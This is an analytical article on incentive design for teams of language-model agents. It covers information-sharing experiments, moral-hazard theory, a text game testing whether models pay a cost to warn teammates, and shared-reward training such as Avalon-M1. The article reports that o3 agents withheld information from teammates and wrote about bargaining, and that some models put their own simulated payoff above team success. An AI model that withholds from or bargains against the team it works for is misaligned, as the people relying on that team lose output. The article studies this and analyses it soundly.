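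If each agent is waiting for another to send first, longer runs may help. Teams of o3 agents completed 15, 34 and 80 tasks in runs of 10, 20 and 30 rounds. Their share of the ceiling rose from 15% to 25%, although results varied widely among the longest runs. Teams of o3-mini agents stayed near half of the ceiling at all three lengths.

### Withholding or overload

The evidence of deliberate withholding is much weaker for o3-mini, even though its output fell by two thirds when software took over requesting information. At the start of a run, an agent lacks about seven of the eight pieces of information that its two tasks need. Each round, the software requests every missing piece from all the agents listed as holding it. As copies spread, each missing piece therefore generates several requests. For o3-mini, messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3, which implies that total traffic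 nearly doubled. Overload may therefore explain some of the apparent withholding.

The fall in its response rate, from 94.6% to 76.5%, may not be enough to explain the result. If each request had an independent 76.5% chance of an answer in each round, and a task needed four pieces from other agents, the last piece would arrive after about 1.9 rounds of asking on average, instead of one. A task would then take 2.9 rounds instead of two, and output would be about two thirds of the ceiling, far above 17.2%. The loss would be larger if agents kept refusing the same requests, because one missing piece blocks a task for as long as the refusal lasts, and an agent with two blocked tasks can submit nothing. Either pattern could produce the same average response rate, so the average doesn't show which one occurred.

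The response rate of o3-mini may not have fallen at all. Yadav and colleagues give its baseline rate as 94.6% in one place and 70.5% in another, both for the 20-round setting with an output of 102.8 tasks. If 70.5% is right, o3-mini answered at least as large a share of requests after the automation as before it.

GPT-5-mini's results are harder to explain by withholding. When software made the requests, the share it answered rose from 45.4% to 65.0%, but its output fell from 79 tasks to 38. It also submitted only 70.5% of the tasks that were ready, down from 95.1%. Greater unwillingness to share can't explain these declines. Overload may not fully explain them either, since the reported averages imply roughly 800 messages per run in both conditions. Answers may have come too late or gone to agents that still lacked other pieces.

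Automating the answers has a related problem, because it stops the agent from withholding information but also relieves it of the work of answering. o3 submitted only 44.6% of the tasks for which it had all the information when it ran everything itself, but it submitted all of them when software handled the answers. A cleaner test would have software choose the requests but keep their number at the baseline level, so that only their quality changed.

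For o3, however, the automation does not fully explain the evidence of withholding. Its output was about equally low whether its agents or software made the requests, it answered about 60% of requests in both conditions, and its agents often wrote about bargaining. The most reasonable reading is that o3 both withheld information and managed its work badly. For o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, the experiment does not distinguish withholding from poor management.

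### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues then tested three changes separately. The first added a procedure to the prompt that told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as they could. The second paid the sender $1,000, or 10% of a task's value, for each piece of information it truthfully shared. The third limited what agents could see by removing the public system messages, each agent's record of its own earlier thoughts, and the board that showed everyone's revenue. The table again gives output as a percentage of perfect play.

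| Model | Baseline | Explicit procedure | Bonus for sharing | Reduced visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 80.8% | 79.8% | 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 68.5% | 61.7% | 55.0% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 63.1% | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 81.6% | 67.3% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 76.9% | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 36.8% | 33.4% | 31.6% |
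| o3 | 16.9% | 30.8% | 49.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.0% | 12.4% |

The bonus raised o3's output by 190.7%, to about half the ceiling. This is the largest effect of any remedy and the best evidence that o3 could have shared more than it did. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 4.7%, well within the variation between runs. The inequality predicts the direction of o3's response, but it doesn't explain why o3 still fell far short of perfect play.

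It is less clear how the bonus worked. The share of requests that o3 answered rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%, while the share of ready tasks that it submitted rose from 44.6% to 77.4%, even though the bonus paid for sending and not for submitting. Perhaps an agent manages its own work better when it no longer puts effort into bargaining. An agent offered payment also learns that the designer wants it to share, and a prompt that said so without offering money might have some of the same effect.

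The explicit procedure partially tests that idea because it doesn't change the payoffs. It raised o3's output by 82.6%, even though o3 answered a slightly smaller share of requests than before (56.5%). GPT-5-mini and o3-mini both did better with the procedure than with the bonus. Yadav and colleagues had grouped these two with o3 as models that withhold, and argued that incentives fix withholding while instructions fix incompetence. Only o3 fits this pattern. They also describe GPT-5-mini inconsistently, as limited by cooperation when discussing the automated runs and by competence when discussing the remedies.

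Reducing visibility helped o3-mini more than either of the other changes. It removed the revenue board, which listed every agent's earnings in dollars each round. The board may have had the same effect as relative pay, because a model that read it as a ranking would have had a reason to withhold, even though its actual pay did not depend on rank. But the change also removed the record of earlier thoughts, which could carry an early plan to bargain from round to round, so the experiment does not show which removal mattered. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15% under the same change, possibly because it had used the public information to coordinate, although its runs varied widely.

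The bonus cost more than "10%" suggests because it was paid for each piece. A task that needs four pieces from others generates $4,000 in bonuses on $10,000 of revenue. Yadav and colleagues added this money from outside instead of deducting it from the team's earnings. That costs nothing in a simulation, but a firm would have to weigh real bonuses against the extra output, whereas an explicit procedure is free.

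Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer models, so o3's behaviour should not be taken as representative of current systems. Related work suggests that agents still have difficulty sharing information. According to *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), language-model agents still do not reliably combine their private information into good joint decisions, and need to recognise their own uncertainty and interpret that of others. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* attributes failures in even simple coordination games to a limited understanding of the problem and poor reasoning about partners. Both papers suggest that the agents lack ability, which a bonus for sharing would not give them.

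## Paying each agent a share of the team's output

An agent that receives a share of the team's output supplies all the effort its help requires but gets only part of the benefit. Holmström (1982) showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* why no rule for dividing all of the output among the team's members generally solves this problem when effort is hidden.

### Why the shares are too small

Suppose each unit of an agent's effort adds 10 to the team's output, and an effort of *e* costs the agent *e*²/2. A little more effort then costs *e* per unit. More effort is worthwhile for the team as long as it costs less than the 10 it adds, so the efficient effort is 10. An agent with a share *s* of the output receives only 10 × *s* for each unit of effort, so it stops at 10 × *s*, which is the efficient effort only if *s* is 1.

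Effort is efficient when its marginal product, the output that a little more of it adds, equals its marginal cost. An agent stops adding effort when its share times the marginal product equals the marginal cost. The two conditions agree for every agent only if each agent's share of an extra unit of output is 1, so in a team of *n* agents the shares would have to add up to *n*. If the team divides exactly what it produces, the shares add up to 1. At least one agent therefore receives less than the full return on its effort and works less than is efficient.

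| Agents | Equal share | Effort of each | Team output | Output minus costs | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 5 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3.33 | 100 | 83 | 150 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1 | 100 | 95 | 500 |

In this example, ten agents with equal shares produce no more than one agent working alone. Other cost curves would give different totals, but some shortfall would remain.

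Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls the three-step argument a "fake proof" because it assumes that pay changes smoothly with output, which leaves out rules that cut somebody's pay sharply as soon as output falls below a target. The full proof shows that these rules fail too. Suppose two agents both make the efficient effort, for an output of 200, and one of them cuts its effort from 10 to 9.9. Output falls by 1, and the agent saves 0.995 in effort. To deter it, the rule must cut its pay by at least 0.995. But nobody can see which agent cut its effort, and either could have, so the rule must cut both agents' pay by that much, a total of at least 1.99. A team that divides exactly what it produces can cut total pay by only 1, the fall in output.

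The proof depends on agents being able to vary their effort in small steps. The last bit of efficient effort adds barely more to the team's output than it costs the agent, so an agent that receives any share below 1 does better by withholding it. Help is often all or nothing, as with the coding specialist's decoders, and then an agent gains from helping if its share exceeds its cost of helping divided by the benefit to the team.

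### A third party that keeps the money

Holmström's remedy is to stop requiring the agents' pay to add up to the team's output. In Border's version, each agent receives a fixed bonus if the team reaches the efficient output and nothing otherwise. With the two agents above, the principal could pay each of them 60 if output reaches 200. An agent that makes the efficient effort is left with 10 after its effort cost of 50. If it does any less, it loses the whole bonus, so its best alternative is to do nothing and receive nothing. If either agent falls short, both lose their bonuses and the principal keeps the money. Holmström saw this as a new role for the principal, and as a reason why firms with outside owners might do better than partnerships whose members divide everything among themselves.

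One weakness of the scheme is that both agents may do nothing. If one agent idles, the other would need an effort of 20, at a cost of 200, to earn a bonus of 60, so it idles too. Both working and both idling are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its choice alone. Idling is a practical problem in training because a team that never reaches the target never receives a reward to learn from.

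The principal also gains when the team just misses its target. At an output of 200 it pays 120 in bonuses and keeps 80, but at 199 it pays no bonuses and keeps all 199. It could secretly offer one agent 60 to work slightly less. That agent would get the same pay for less effort, the principal would have 139 instead of 80, and the other agent would lose its bonus despite doing all its work. The principal needs some reason not to cheat, such as its reputation with future teams.

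A target that leaves no slack punishes a team for bad luck as well as for idleness. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that the remedy does not generally produce efficient effort from agents that dislike risk. He proposed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all the agents but one when output is low. The penalties can go to the spared agent, so the money stays in the team, and the risk of being punished deters risk-averse agents from shirking. The contract should not deter an agent that maximises its average reward, as reinforcement learning usually trains agents to do, because such an agent gives full weight to its chance of being spared and collecting the penalties.

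More detailed measurement can replace the third party. *Moral Hazard in Teams* assumes a single measure of output, whereas *Joint Production in Teams* allows several. It finds that a team can generally balance its budget and get efficient effort, without fines that agents can't pay, if the number of measures exceeds the total number of effort choices divided by *n* − 1. Three agents who each choose one kind of effort need more than 3/2 measures, so two are enough. If each agent also chooses how much to help, there are six effort choices, and the team needs four measures. Ten agents who each make both choices need only three. Coding teams often have separate tests for each part of a program, and these could serve as the measures if different agents' failures produce different patterns of test results.

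Repeated interaction is another substitute. According to *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017), agents that keep working together can reach efficient effort through bonuses that each side honours to protect the relationship. The paper adds that a team may not know whom to help. For example, the cyclist Mark Cavendish complained that his team put its effort into a leader who was unwell on a day when Cavendish was strong.

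If none of these solutions is available, the principal can still choose unequal shares. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2026), in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, study a principal that keeps part of the output, sees only the project's outcome, and cannot fine anyone. When the principal gives one agent a stronger incentive to work, teammates whose work becomes more valuable as a result also work harder, while teammates whose work the agent's work can replace have a reason to free-ride. The best contract accounts for both responses, and as they get stronger, it shifts pay from agents that produce the most alone to agents whose effort makes others' effort more productive. In a numerical example, a principal that ignored strong interactions missed out on most of the profit it could have made. So equal shares, which most experiments with language models use, may be a poor choice when some team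 members are better placed to help.

### The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game

Malenfant turned the conflict between a private share and a private cost into a text game for language models, the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. The numbers come from one researcher's work on one artificial game, so they need to be replicated independently.

The agents form a ring, and each owns a case with four options. Every agent can see how much each option is worth, but one option in each case is unsafe, and only the previous agent in the ring can find out which. In the work stage, an agent either answers an easy question about its own case or pays a fee to look up the unsafe option in the next agent's case. An agent that looked up an unsafe option can then post an anonymous warning. Finally, every agent chooses an option in its own case, and the team succeeds if they all choose their best safe option.

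In one example, agent 1's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the one worth 13 is unsafe. Agent 2's are worth 11, 10, 7 and 5, and the one worth 11 is unsafe. Agent 1 could earn a reward at once by naming its least valuable option. If each agent instead looks up and posts which of the other's options is unsafe, agent 1 chooses the option worth 8, agent 2 chooses the one worth 10, and the team succeeds. In the main version of the game, the most valuable option is always the unsafe one, but agents can't learn this from the rules. An agent that receives no warning and takes the most valuable option therefore makes the team fail.

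A correct answer to the easy question pays 0.35, which Malenfant writes as *w*<sub>L</sub>. A correct final choice pays 0.15. Team success pays *w*<sub>T</sub> = 0.50 for each member of the team, or 1 in total for two agents. The fee *k* is 0.10 in the standard setting. With equal shares, and assuming that an agent chooses correctly only if it receives a warning, one agent's payoffs are:

| This agent | Partner helps | Partner answers its own question |
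|---|---|---|
| Helps | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Helping raises an agent's payoff by 0.05 if its partner also helps, but lowers it by 0.45 if its partner doesn't. Both agents helping and both refusing are therefore equilibria. The payoff is higher when both help, but refusing is safer. An agent that maximizes only its own payoff should help only if it estimates at least a 90% chance that its partner will.

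### The switching share with scripted partners

With Malenfant's scripted partners, team success depends entirely on the tested agent. The agent receives the 0.15 for its own final choice whatever it does. If it helps, it also receives its share *α* of the total team reward, *n* × *w*<sub>T</sub>, and pays the fee. If it refuses, it also receives *w*<sub>L</sub>. Helping is the better choice when

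*n* × *α* × *w*<sub>T</sub> − *k* > *w*<sub>L</sub>.

The agent should switch at the share that makes the two sides equal:

*α*\* = (*w*<sub>L</sub> + *k*)/(*n* × *w*<sub>T</sub>) = (0.35 + *k*)/(2 × 0.50) = 0.35 + *k*.

With a fee of 0.10 and a share of 0.40, an agent earns 0.15 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.45 by helping and 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 by refusing. If it refuses, it gains 0.05 and its partner loses 0.75, which is the partner's 0.60 share of the team reward plus the 0.15 for a correct final choice. At a share of 0.50, the agent earns 0.55 by helping, so its interest matches the team's. Helping earns the agent more than refusing when its share is above 0.45.

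Five models each made 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of fee and share. They also answered 1,005 questions that checked whether they understood which action paid more.

| Model | Mean error in switching share | Helped when it lowered own payoff | Helped when it raised own payoff | Payoff questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
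| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 46.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No switch | 70.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Fable 5 | No switch | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |

Nearly all the difference between Sol's and Nemotron's mean errors comes from how often each helped when helping and not helping had equal payoffs. Malenfant tested shares 0.05 below the predicted switch, exactly at it, where the payoffs are equal, and 0.05 above it, then estimated by interpolation where helping reached 50%. With this method, an agent that followed its payoff perfectly would show an error of 0.025 if it always or never helped at ties, and no error if it chose at random. Sol helped at 68.9% of ties and Nemotron at 2.7%. When the payoffs differed, both models almost always chose the higher one for themselves.

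Opus has a similar error but a very different pattern. It helped in only 14.8% of decisions when helping meant giving up just 0.05, but in about 59% when it meant giving up more. No fixed weight on the partner's reward can explain why it was more willing to give up a large gain than a small one. In its written reasons, Opus usually followed the payoffs near the switching point, but it sometimes rejected the private gain, saying it would lead to an unsafe choice. This reason became common when the gain was larger.

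Fable gave the same kind of reason almost every time. In one case it wrote, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." When the gain was larger, Fable called it modest or synthetic. The gain was indeed synthetic, since the payoffs existed only as numbers in the prompt. Fable might act differently if the reward were compute it needed for its own task.

The prompt's wording may also have encouraged these answers. It displayed the payoffs, so the near-perfect scores on the payoff questions are unsurprising. It also asked for a one-line reason with a check of the payoffs and a "safety-or-format" check, and the game calls the dangerous option "unsafe". A model trained to avoid harm could read the choice as a safety test. The same payoffs in a story about sales commissions might produce less help. However, all five models received the same wording, so the wording alone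 can't explain why Sol and Fable behaved so differently.

### Freely acting partners

Malenfant also let copies of the same model play the whole game, with equal shares and 45 episodes at each fee. The table shows how often the agents helped, followed by how often the team succeeded.

| Fee | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93.3% | 55.6% / 0% |
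| 0.15 | 98.9% / 97.8% | 86.7% / 66.7% | 5.6% / 0% |
| 0.20 | 77.8% / 57.8% | 53.3% / 28.9% | 1.1% / 0% |
| 0.30 | 70.0% / 48.9% | 45.6% / 17.8% | 1.1% / 0% |
| 0.40 | 4.4% / 0% | 13.3% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

According to the theory, helping is an agent's best reply to a helping partner only if the fee is at most 0.15. But both agents earn more when both help than when both refuse, as long as the fee is below 0.30. Between these fees, the game is a social dilemma. At a fee of 0.20, for example, each agent earns 0.45 if both help and 0.35 if both refuse, but an agent that refuses while its partner helps earns 0.50.

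Sol often helped in this range, but with a scripted partner it never helped when helping lowered its own payoff. The contrast is clearest at a fee of 0.20 and a share of one half, where a scripted partner and a freely acting partner that helps offer the same payoffs, 0.45 for helping and 0.50 for refusing. Sol helped its scripted partner in 0% of decisions and a copy of itself in 77.8%. Fable did the opposite, so which model looks more generous depends on whether the partner is scripted. When helping a scripted partner lowered its payoff by 0.05, Fable helped in 99.8% of decisions across all the fees, but it helped a copy of itself in only 1.1% at a fee of 0.20.

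The most likely explanation for Sol is that the two designs set different tasks. In the scripted version, the agent saw its own payoff from each action and was told to act on it. In the free game, the model saw the reward weights and had to work out the rest. It could reasonably compare everyone helping with nobody helping. An agent that cared only about its own payoff would make the same comparison if it expected a copy of itself to choose as it did. The free runs can't distinguish these two kinds of reasoning, but both predict a switch near 0.30, roughly where Sol and Opus fell below 50%.

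Fable's refusals need a different explanation. With scripted partners, the benefit of helping and the harm of refusing were both certain. In the free game, a warning helps only if the other agent reads and uses it, and the reward for team success also depends on the other agent's own lookup. At the standard fee, an agent whose partner helps less than 45% of the time can't profit from helping, even if it receives the entire team reward. Fable's agents helped only 26.7% of the time at that fee, so an agent with such a partner earned more by refusing. Concern for the other agent's safety could still have justified a warning, but that concern evidently influenced Fable much less when the harm was uncertain and the model had to work out the consequences itself.

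Unwillingness to help was not the only reason Fable's teams never succeeded. With no fee, its agents looked up the danger more than half the time, so both agents in a team should have done so in about 14 of the 45 episodes if they chose independently, but no team succeeded. Nearly all of Fable's choices in the work stage were valid, but only about half of its agents produced valid output at every stage they had to complete, and agents that looked up the danger rarely made the correct final choice. The scoring rules treat a missing final choice as an unsafe one. Malenfant does not identify the cause of the invalid output. In a separate attempt to optimise Fable's prompts, its provider refused the requests as a cybersecurity risk, so refusals might also have spoiled some of these runs. The fall in helping was still real, because at the highest fee every Fable agent gave a valid and correct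 answer to its own question.

Invalid output makes the other models' results harder to interpret. Muse Spark 1.1 helped 76.7% of the time with no fee and 3.3% at a fee of 0.40, but it never earned the reward for its own question. The share of its agents with valid output fell from 72.2% to 3.3%, and the scoring counts a missing action as a refusal to help. The drop in helping therefore shows that the fee changed its behaviour, but not that it chose its own reward. Nemotron-3 Ultra, which followed its payoff closely with scripted partners, helped only 48.9% of the time in the free game even with no fee.

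Smaller models mostly failed. A program that chose at random among valid actions succeeded in 11.7% of episodes, and only three of the fourteen models with publicly available parameters did better. Failure in this game is therefore weak evidence of selfishness unless the model can complete the steps of the task.

Since moral hazard depends on hidden effort, Malenfant also tested thirteen of these publicly available models with the author's name on each warning. The average rate of helping changed by 0.2 percentage points. The names gave agents no private reason to help, because they did not affect anyone's reward and the game ended after one round. Visible effort might matter more if a principal could reward it or a teammate could return the favour.

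### Larger rewards and larger teams

Raising the reward for team success should have the opposite effect to raising the fee. Malenfant varied this reward, *w*<sub>T</sub>, from 0 to 1 in teams of two, with the fee fixed at 0.10. Once *w*<sub>T</sub> exceeds 0.30, both agents do better if they both help than if they both refuse. But an agent whose partner helps does best by helping too only when *w*<sub>T</sub> is at least 0.45.

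| Team reward per agent | GPT-5.6 Sol helped | Claude Opus 4.8 helped | Fable 5 helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% | 2.2% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.40 | 90.0% | 88.9% | 3.3% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 84.4% | 20.0% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 96.7% | 67.8% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 93.3% | 64.4% |

Sol and Opus again switched to helping near the point where it becomes better for the pair. At a reward of 0.40, each could have gained 0.05 by letting a helpful partner do the work, but both helped about 90% of the time. This supports the view that they compared joint outcomes. Fable needed a much larger reward before it helped, and its teams still never succeeded. At 0.50, it helped 20.0% of the time here and 26.7% when Malenfant ran the same setting for the fee experiment, so differences of a few points in these tables may be due to chance.

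Malenfant then increased the team from two agents to ten. The team succeeds only if every agent chooses correctly, so each agent's help is worthwhile only if all the others help too. The second column shows how likely each of the others must be to help, if they decide independently, for helping to be worthwhile.

| Agents | Needed from each of the others | Sol helped / team succeeded | Opus helped / team succeeded |
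|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.0% | 100% / 100% | 90.0% / 77.8% |
| 3 | 94.9% | 100% / 100% | 74.1% / 31.1% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 97.3% / 86.7% | 38.2% / 2.2% |
| 10 | 98.8% | 96.0% / 68.9% | 14.7% / 0% |

Sol's willingness to help barely changed, but its teams of ten failed more often because small individual error rates add up. If each of ten agents is right 96% of the time, all ten are right about 66% of the time, close to the observed 68.9%. Sol's agents also helped more than their own payoffs justified. The chance that nine such partners would all help was about 69%, well below the 90% needed to make helping worthwhile. Opus mostly stopped helping and answered its own questions instead, though its output remained valid throughout. A cautious agent would do the same if it doubted its partners, but the experiment did not measure what Opus expected of them.

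Smaller shares can't explain Opus's decline in larger teams. The total reward for success grows with the team, from 1 for two agents to 5 for ten, so an equal share is always worth 0.50. If the principal kept the total at 1, each member of a team of three would receive 0.33, less than the 0.45 cost of helping, and would lose by helping even if its partners were perfectly reliable. The runs with larger teams did not test smaller shares, though Malenfant's scripted runs did.

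## Training agents on one common team reward

When a program copies the team reward in full to every agent, each agent's share *s* is 1, so Holmström's theorem about teams that divide what they produce doesn't apply. The agents still face a learning problem, because each agent's reward mixes the effects of its own actions with those of the other agents' actions.

### Copied and divided rewards

Dividing a reward discourages help only when the helper alone bears some of the loss that helping causes. The table compares the possible cases for the decoders in a team of ten, where helping brings a gain of 5 and a loss of 2.

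| Who bears the cost | Team reward | Change in the helper's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The helper alone | Divided equally | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 |
| The helper alone | Copied in full | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| The team, through lower output | Divided equally | (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3 |
| The team, through lower output | Copied in full | 5 − 2 = 3 |

Some training algorithms treat the last two rows alike. Jha and colleagues, for example, divide the gap between a team's reward and the average by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the principal divides every reward by ten, the gap and the standard deviation both shrink tenfold, and the update to the model stays the same. With such an algorithm, copying the reward instead of dividing it makes a difference only if some penalty is applied separately from the common reward.

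Jha and colleagues include a penalty for communication in the team reward. A team that fails receives 0, and a team that succeeds receives 1 minus a quarter of the fraction of its token allowance it used. In one of their tasks, four agents had 8,192 tokens each, so an 80-token message lowered a successful team's reward by about 0.0006. Every member lost that amount, whoever wrote the message, so no agent had an individual incentive to leave the writing to others.

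The principal also has to combine several agents' results into one number. Jha and colleagues count a team as successful if any member gives the correct answer. They decided against averaging the members' results because that would reward each agent for its own correct answer and encourage the agents to solve the problem separately.

### Noise from teammates

The learning problem grows with the size of the team. Suppose that each agent's contribution to output varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 3 units. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the output of *n* agents has a variance of 9*n*. Suppose also that one agent sometimes writes the decoders, which raises team output by 3 units.

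To detect this gain, training must compare the average reward over *m* attempts with help and *m* attempts without it. The difference between the two averages has a variance of 2 × 9*n*/*m*. The gain of 3 is twice the standard error of that difference when

*m* = 8*n*.

| Agents | Standard deviation of team reward | Attempts needed with help, and again without |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 16 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 80 |
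| 100 | 30 | 800 |

The gain from helping is the same in every row, but the noise around it grows with team size. Difference rewards and related methods are designed to leave out the agents whom the help doesn't affect. A reward that did this would need only 16 attempts of each kind at any team size.

Giving all the agents the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, offsets much of this noise. If ten agents are copies of one model and face the same kind of choice, each attempt gives the model ten decisions about helping to learn from instead of one. The number of attempts needed then stays roughly constant as the team grows, although each attempt uses more computation. The advantage shrinks when agents have different roles, because a tester's decisions reveal less about what a programmer should do.

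### Lazy agents

An agent can stop contributing even when the reward signal is accurate. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the "lazy agent" problem, using the example of two footballers whose common reward is the number of goals. If the better player scores with 30% of shots and the weaker one with 10%, each shot that the weaker player takes in the other's place lowers the team's expected total by 0.2 goals. The weaker player therefore learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice it needs to improve.

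The weaker player stands still because its clumsy early attempts lower a reward that it fully shares. More data would only give a more precise estimate of that loss. This differs from free-riding, because the player saves no private effort by standing still.

Sunehag and colleagues tested pairs of agents in small mazes where each agent saw only a few squares around it. When a single learner controlled both agents, it sometimes settled on a policy in which only one was active. When each agent learned on its own from the team reward, it could be rewarded for things its partner did out of sight. In one game, the team earned 3 points when an agent picked up an object and 5 when it delivered one, so an agent received 5 points for its partner's delivery regardless of its own actions.

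Their method, which learned to split the team's expected reward into a part for each agent, did much better than both alternatives. But in the version of this game with a single narrow corridor, it produced a lazy agent unless the two agents shared weights, so that each could do whatever the other learned.

Zarov and colleagues, however, cite later work from 2020 and 2022 in which agents trained on the team reward alone did as well as agents trained with methods built for credit assignment, on tests based on the video game StarCraft.

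### Common and individual rewards compared

Jha and colleagues' number-sharing task gives direct evidence that a common reward can produce help that an individual reward doesn't. Early in training on the common reward, about half the teams included an agent that never sent its number. By the end, about 80% of teams had settled on one broadcast per agent. Training a model to imitate its own successful teams raised success to only 35%, while the common reward raised it to 93%.

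A second task gave a different result. Four agents searched separate copies of the same branching maze, and the team succeeded as soon as one of them found the exit. They could message each other to claim branches or report dead ends. Agents with a common reward succeeded 19 percentage points more often when they could send messages. But agents rewarded only for finding the exit themselves did about as well as those with the common reward.

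Jha and colleagues explain this by noting that any agent can find the exit alone, so teammates' reports help it earn its own reward. That explains why an agent would read messages, but not why it would send them. The maze agents may have sent messages because they began by imitating demonstrations that included them, whereas the number-sharing agents had no demonstrations. Individual rewards may have been enough to maintain the habit of sending messages, but not to create it.

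The sharing that agents learned in teams of four also carried over only partly to larger teams. If each teammate's number has a 95% chance of reaching an agent correctly, the agent will have all the numbers right 86% of the time in a team of four but only 46% of the time in a team of sixteen. In the experiment, the common-reward agents kept their advantage in teams of twelve, but every method performed poorly in teams of sixteen.

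### How Avalon-M1 works

Avalon-M1 is a much larger test of the common reward. Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 kinds of task, including programming, science and trading. At the start of a task, the chief agent plans the work, decides how many specialists to use, and gives each one a role and a set of tools. The program sets the maximum number of specialists for each task, from zero to eight. All the agents use the same weights, so a "Data Engineer" and a "Verifier" differ only in the text they have read.

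Different agents can trigger different rewards, for example when one of them submits code that passes more tests. The program adds up everything that any agent earned during the attempt:

*R* = *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r*<sub>*N*</sub>,

where *r*<sub>*k*</sub> is the total that agent *k* collected. Sixteen teams attempt the same task. For most tasks, the program calculates how far each team's total lies above or below the average of the sixteen, measured in standard deviations. This figure is the team's advantage, and training applies it to every token that any member wrote.

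Suppose the sixteen teams pass 60 tests on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and one team passes 75. Its advantage is 1.5. Training then makes everything its members wrote more probable, including the message about the missing decoders, the code that filled the gap and any jokes on the message board. Jokes are probably about as common in the unsuccessful teams, so the increases and decreases in their probability should roughly cancel out over many tasks. Messages that unblock a teammate should appear more often in successful teams, so training should gradually reinforce them.

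The model does receive some individual feedback. A malformed or failed tool call brings a penalty on the tokens of the step that caused it. But the program does not estimate how much each agent contributed to the result.

A common reward by itself gives a team no reason to work in parallel, because a slow team can earn as much as a fast one. Zarov and colleagues therefore stopped each attempt at a deadline, which rose from two hours at the start of training to just over five at the end, and counted only the rewards earned by then. Many of the tasks they chose were scored on partial progress, such as the proportion of tests passed, so that an unfinished attempt still produced a useful signal. The deadline also means that time spent helping can reduce the team's reward, so explaining the decoders is worthwhile only if it saves the teammate more productive time than it takes from the specialist.

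The program also penalised teams for hiring fewer specialists than their limit allowed, in proportion to the shortfall. This stopped the model from avoiding teamwork altogether, but it also means the number of specialists Avalon-M1 hired is not evidence that hiring them was worthwhile.

Large batches helped average out the noise. Each update used 200 groups of sixteen attempts at first, and as many as 900 groups later in training. Zarov and colleagues still consider the signal noisy, because the attempts are long, involve several agents and cover many kinds of task. They doubt the method alone would extend easily to teams of hundreds of agents.

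Moonshot made a different choice for Kimi K2.5, in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs up to 100 sub-agents. According to Zarov and colleagues, Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents' weights fixed, citing instability and the difficulty of assigning credit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a further measure, "Critical-Steps", which distinguishes real parallel progress from work that only looks parallel.

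Fixing the sub-agents' weights keeps their behavior steadier while the orchestrator learns. But training then can't teach the sub-agents to notice that a teammate is stuck or to offer help, so any improvement in cooperation has to come from how the orchestrator divides the work and instructs them. The two systems use different models and tasks, so their results don't show which choice works better.

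### Changes in helping and teamwork

Zarov and colleagues found that planned or offered help rose from 10% to nearly 60% of runs in teams with at least two specialists. Later offers were often more specific. In a betting task, one specialist couldn't find a model in the shared files, so it asked the teammate building it for an update and offered to help.

Longer runs gave agents more time to make an offer, but this can't explain most of the increase. The average run lengthened from 1.3 to 2.5 hours. If the chance of an offer per hour had stayed constant, the proportion would have risen from 10% to only about 18%. Changes in the mix of tasks may account for some of the rest.

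The measure doesn't show whether the help arrived. It also doesn't show that the common reward caused the increase, because Zarov and colleagues didn't train a comparison group of models rewarded for their own output. A model might offer more help simply because training made it better at following what its teammates were doing.

Peer review gives somewhat better evidence that help reached teammates. The proportion of teams with at least one review of a member's work rose from 40% to 67%. Agents' token use for writing and reading reviews rose from about 900 to 2,900 per hour, so longer runs don't explain that increase. In one programming task, a test engineer traced a failure to a teammate's function and suggested a repair. The teammate applied it and reported a score of 36 out of 37.

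Some reviews were wrong. In a chemistry task, one specialist "corrected" a teammate by calling a ring of four carbon atoms a three-membered ring, and the teammate had to fix the error. A count of reviews would include wrong reviews as well as correct ones.

The teams also changed how they divided the work. In 15 software environments, lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11% of the specialists hired. Other specialists read a lead's working record 15 times as often as another colleague's. The leads wrote much of the program themselves instead of acting mainly as managers, while others tested and reviewed it.

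Coordination took 12% of working time in teams limited to one specialist and 30% in those limited to eight. Among teams of two to four specialists, those that spent 5–15% of their time coordinating earned the highest rewards relative to other attempts at the same task. For teams of five to eight, the best range was 15–20%. Teams that hardly coordinated or spent over 40% of their time on it did worse than average. Difficult problems may require more coordination, so these differences don't establish how much is best.

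### Did the teams produce more?

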